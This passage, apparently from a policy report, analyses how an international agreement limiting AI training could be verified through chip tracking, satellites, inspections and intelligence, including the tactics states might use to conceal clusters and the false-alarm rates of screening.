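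Satellites would add little at the declared sites, because inspectors can count the chips there, while an estimate of power based on cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of 1.4. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors look for a random sample of the chips on the register. If 2 percent of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 150 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time, whether the site was supposed to hold 10,000 chips or 100,000. Security cameras could show whether any chips were removed between visits.

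Intelligence agencies would be more useful for finding undeclared data centers. They could start before the treaty took effect, so that each government had its own list of foreign data centers to compare with the register. Analysts would then look for unlisted buildings with large cooling systems or electrical substations. A state could bury the power line to a secret site, but Scher and colleagues point out that the digging would be slow and visible to satellites. A state could also hide chips in a factory that already used a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter.

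They also rate how useful each method would be for checking another country, by the size of the cluster in H100-equivalents:

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial pictures | Very | Very | Somewhat | No | No |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Very | Very | No | No | No |
| Tracking of chip sales | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Human intelligence and interviews | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
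| Whistleblower programmes | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |

These ratings are judgments, but the limit for satellites agrees with the evidence from cooling equipment. Below about 1,000 H100-equivalents, the search depends on people and sales records.

Chip accounts would limit the size of any cluster that the search missed, though about a million H100-equivalents might remain untraced in the public accounts. New chips would be easier to track than old ones because inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a declared site. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips.

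A state might instead spread its chips among thousands of small sites, each below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and connect them over the internet. MIRI simulated this tactic and then added a memory limit to the draft's definition of a cluster, according to its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). In the simulation, the change nearly doubled the cost of a large secret training run and increased the number of sites needed fivefold. The simulation extrapolates from smaller experiments, so the exact figures are uncertain. Each small site would still be just as hard to see, but a cheating state would need tens of thousands of them, and any technician who visited one could report the project.

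If intelligence pointed to a particular building, a state could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The owner could erase its records in that time but could hardly remove thousands of servers unnoticed. Inspectors would not need the records to establish a violation, because any undeclared cluster above the limit would break the treaty, whatever it had computed.

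However, an Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would have to rely on its own intelligence to decide how to respond. That response could include sabotage or even military strikes, which the draft permits as a last resort against a state that is trying to build superintelligence.

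Governments may also hesitate to request an inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that nobody has carried out a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the treaty allows them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to request one when the violator has a powerful patron. The three authors would let anomalies in the monitoring data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to make an accusation. But states would have to supply much of that data, and false alarms would also trigger inspections.

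The last step is to check what the declared chips compute, which outsiders cannot see. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would record the data passing between chips or measure how much power the chips used. Trusted computers could also repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run to see whether the results matched the owner's account. In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that a state could probably evade such technical checks until researchers had made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, so an early agreement would depend more on people and intelligence than a later one.

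Skilled inspectors might be hard to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### How much of the work intelligence would do

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. National means could contribute very different amounts to them:

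| What the verifying state has to establish | Main cooperative method | What national means could add |
|---|---|---|
| Owners describe their computations truthfully | Repeating parts of the work on trusted chips | Almost nothing |
| The computations they describe are legal | Tests of the model, its data and its code | Almost nothing, unless the developer publishes the model |
| Declared data centers do no other large work | Power meters and recordings of network traffic | Signs that a supposedly idle site is running |
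| No large data centers are undeclared | Chip tracking and inspections | Places to inspect |

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors have a 95 percent chance of discovering misuse of a declared data center, while the verifying state has only a 30 percent chance of finding a secret one. The government would build a secret one, and the system would catch it only about 30 percent of the time. The verifying state could improve those odds by searching better for undeclared data centers, but not by installing better devices in declared ones.

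But researchers disagree about how much that search can contribute. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence, including spies and hackers, among six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone. They treat satellite pictures as only a supplement, because a state could put its chips underground or in a building that didn't look like a data center. Scher and Thiergart call the search for secret data centers "unlikely to be the load-bearing part" of a system, though they think it might work if it only had to find sites with more than 50,000 chips. The draft treaty gives intelligence a larger role. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the international body would share everything it learned with both.

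All of these researchers would use intelligence to find sites for inspectors to visit, and none would trust satellites alone, so they disagree less than they appear to. A method that a cheat can evade is still useful if evading it creates other evidence. Baker and colleagues describe a state that builds a data center under water to hide it from satellites. The state might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees could reveal the project.

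### When several methods fail together

Suppose a government has four ways to discover a secret data center: satellites, chip accounts, whistleblowers and intercepted communications. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>4</sub>)

where each *p* is the chance that one method works. If every method works half the time, *P* is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, that would be enough to sustain an agreement even when the gain from cheating, *G*, was 10, which requires a chance of nearly nine in ten.

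But these methods may all fail together if a state plans a secret project to evade them. The state could take chips it had bought before the agreement and install them in an existing building on a military base. Satellites would detect no construction, and chip accounts are weakest for old chips. The security service could also choose and watch the staff, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge would weaken any method that relies on people. Large AI projects have usually involved hundreds of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. As AI systems take over more of the work, a secret project may need far fewer people.

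Suppose that 40 percent of secret data centers are hidden this well. Each method has a 5 percent chance of finding one of those and an 80 percent chance of finding any other. Every method still works half the time on average, because 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.5. But the combined chance is now

*P* = 0.4 × (1 − 0.95⁴) + 0.6 × (1 − 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.67

The chance of detection has fallen from 94 to 67 percent, although no method has become worse on average. A government that knew the methods were weak at military bases would always use one, and the chance of catching it would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent. Adding a fifth method with the same weakness would raise this to 23 percent, while adding one that worked half the time even on military bases would raise it to 59 percent. Negotiators would therefore gain most from the right to inspect these bases, the access governments are least willing to give.

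### How many inspections false alarms would cause

Suppose analysts screen the world's data centers once a year, and 1 percent of the innocent ones look suspicious enough to inspect. The table uses the 2023 estimates of the number of data centers that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Its last column assumes that there is also one secret site and that analysts have a 90 percent chance of recognising it:

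| Smallest site screened | Number of sites | Needless inspections a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | about 3 to 13 | about 1 in 5 to 1 in 16 |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 100 to 300 | about 1 in 110 to 1 in 330 |

The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, the same yearly limit the INF Treaty set for each side in its first three years. A country with a quarter of the world's data centers would face about one to three needless inspections a year if analysts screened only sites above 10 megawatts. Screening every site above 0.1 megawatts would call for 25 to 75 needless inspections a year, more than the treaty allows.

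The real number of false alarms at small sites would probably be much higher. A secret data center would be disguised, so analysts would have to screen ordinary buildings too. At the same error rate, one million such buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms.

A second check, such as checking electricity records, would reduce the number of needless inspections. If it cleared nine in ten of the innocent sites, the 100 to 300 needless inspections in the table would fall to between 10 and 30. But if it also wrongly cleared a real site one time in ten, the chance of catching the violation would drop from 90 to 81 percent. The host country would also have to supply the records, so the search for small sites would need its cooperation before any inspector arrived.

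### Cold War rules that could carry over

The draft treaty takes its bans on interference and deliberate concealment almost word for word from the SALT agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found ten bans on interference and seven on concealment, all of them in agreements between two states. Scher and colleagues, however, point to similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is open to all countries but has not entered into force. In an agreement with many members, most would have few satellites and would depend on commercial images or information from larger powers.

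The draft also counts hacking as a national technical means. Read literally, its ban on interfering with such means could stop a company from repairing a flaw in its own network that a foreign government was using to monitor it. The ban protects only methods consistent with international law, but governments disagree about how that law applies to hacking. A rule that covered only satellites and other sensors outside the monitored country would be much easier to follow.

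A ban on concealment would need exceptions because data centers are normally indoors. SALT I let each side keep its usual construction practices. An AI agreement could likewise allow ordinary roofs and walls but prohibit disguised cooling equipment or a fake warehouse around a data center. Encryption would be harder to deal with. SALT II restricted the encryption of telemetry, but AI companies need encryption to protect their models from thieves. Negotiators could leave encryption unrestricted and collect the necessary data through agreed devices instead, though the data center's owner might have to share its encryption keys with those devices. States could also borrow from Cooperative Technical Means by announcing when a data center would be idle, so that others could confirm it with thermal satellites.

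Baker and colleagues recommend a standing commission like the one SALT created, where governments could ask about ambiguous evidence before accusing anyone. If an answer didn't satisfy them, they could investigate the site more closely, demand more intrusive checks, or ask the owner to shut down the suspected chips temporarily.

Such a commission would have to work much faster than its predecessor, which took years to settle what some Soviet silos were for. The draft treaty gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. Even that may be too slow under a low cap, because 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of full speed could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The same chips would take months to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which would leave more time for questions.

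Commercial satellite pictures could ease the disclosure dilemma. An agency that learned of a suspicious site from an informant or a secret satellite could buy a commercial picture of the same place and show it to the commission without revealing anything about its original source. Other governments could order their own pictures to check it. The Federation of American Scientists has already used public pictures to test a company's claims about its data center at Ajman.

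A commercial picture usually proves less than the intelligence behind a request to inspect, but it may be enough to support the request, which only has to show that the place deserves a visit. Buying pictures from companies in several countries would be safer, in case one is faked or a government stops its companies from selling them.

### Better monitoring is also better spying

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman argues that better satellites usually make agreements easier to reach, but better instruments for inspectors may not. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely did some intelligence work, so a more powerful instrument may make a government less willing to let inspectors in. Better methods of concealment also make agreements harder to reach, because the verifying side then needs more access.

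The War on the Rocks article extends this argument to an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Analysts might learn almost nothing from a single report on chip use, but from a long series they could learn how often a laboratory ran experiments and how reliable a country's data centers were. They could use AI to combine the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, and store the reports to study again years later with better systems.

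A government that expected this would have reason to grant inspectors less access, even if it had nothing to hide, so better analysis could leave them with less information. Doubts about the government's compliance would then remain, and opponents of the agreement in the other country could use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks.

A register of data centers would also give rivals a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because other states could more easily disable the chips of a country that kept breaking the treaty. Baker and colleagues respond to the worry about targets by pointing out that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent is more reassuring for countries with nuclear weapons, which can deter an attack, than for countries without them. Smaller members would have another reason for concern, because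 the international body would pass whatever it learned about them to Washington and Beijing unfiltered.

### Limiting what inspectors learn

Vaynman's remedy is "demonstrable control", meaning that the inspected state can confirm for itself what a device collects. Baker and colleagues describe a computer that could examine an AI model and report only whether the model complied. The verifying state would supply and guard the chips, while the inspected state would control everything that left the room. A single "yes" or "no" could not leak a model that takes up terabytes. A series of answers might still reveal when a laboratory finished its models, although reporting on a fixed schedule could hide some of this timing.

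To show that such a device collects nothing else, its makers may have to disclose how it works, which could help a cheat fool it. According to the War on the Rocks article, it is unproven that the monitoring of advanced AI chips could keep evidence of compliance separate from other secrets when the opponent is a state.

Governments could also keep AI chips away from military secrets. Vaynman notes that the security risk of inspections depends partly on whether a limited item shares a site with other capabilities. Under the draft treaty, states should avoid mixing AI chips with other computers, mainly to make the chips easier to monitor. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the START treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. A data center that served only civilian customers could admit inspectors without exposing a weapons program. But one cluster may serve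 commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so governments would have to move their secret work elsewhere first.

Countries would then have military data centers that they did not want anyone to enter, which would be good places to hide a forbidden training run. One solution is to leave these sites closed but limit their size. If training runs were capped at 10^27 FLOP, a country could keep one site of 10,000 H100-equivalents closed, since a run that large would take almost eight years there, and other countries could check by satellite that the site had not grown much. Ten closed sites working together could finish the run in less than ten months, so the agreement would have to limit their number as well. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a country could break the agreement in three days with a single closed site of that size, and a site small enough to be safe would be too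 small to measure reliably by satellite.
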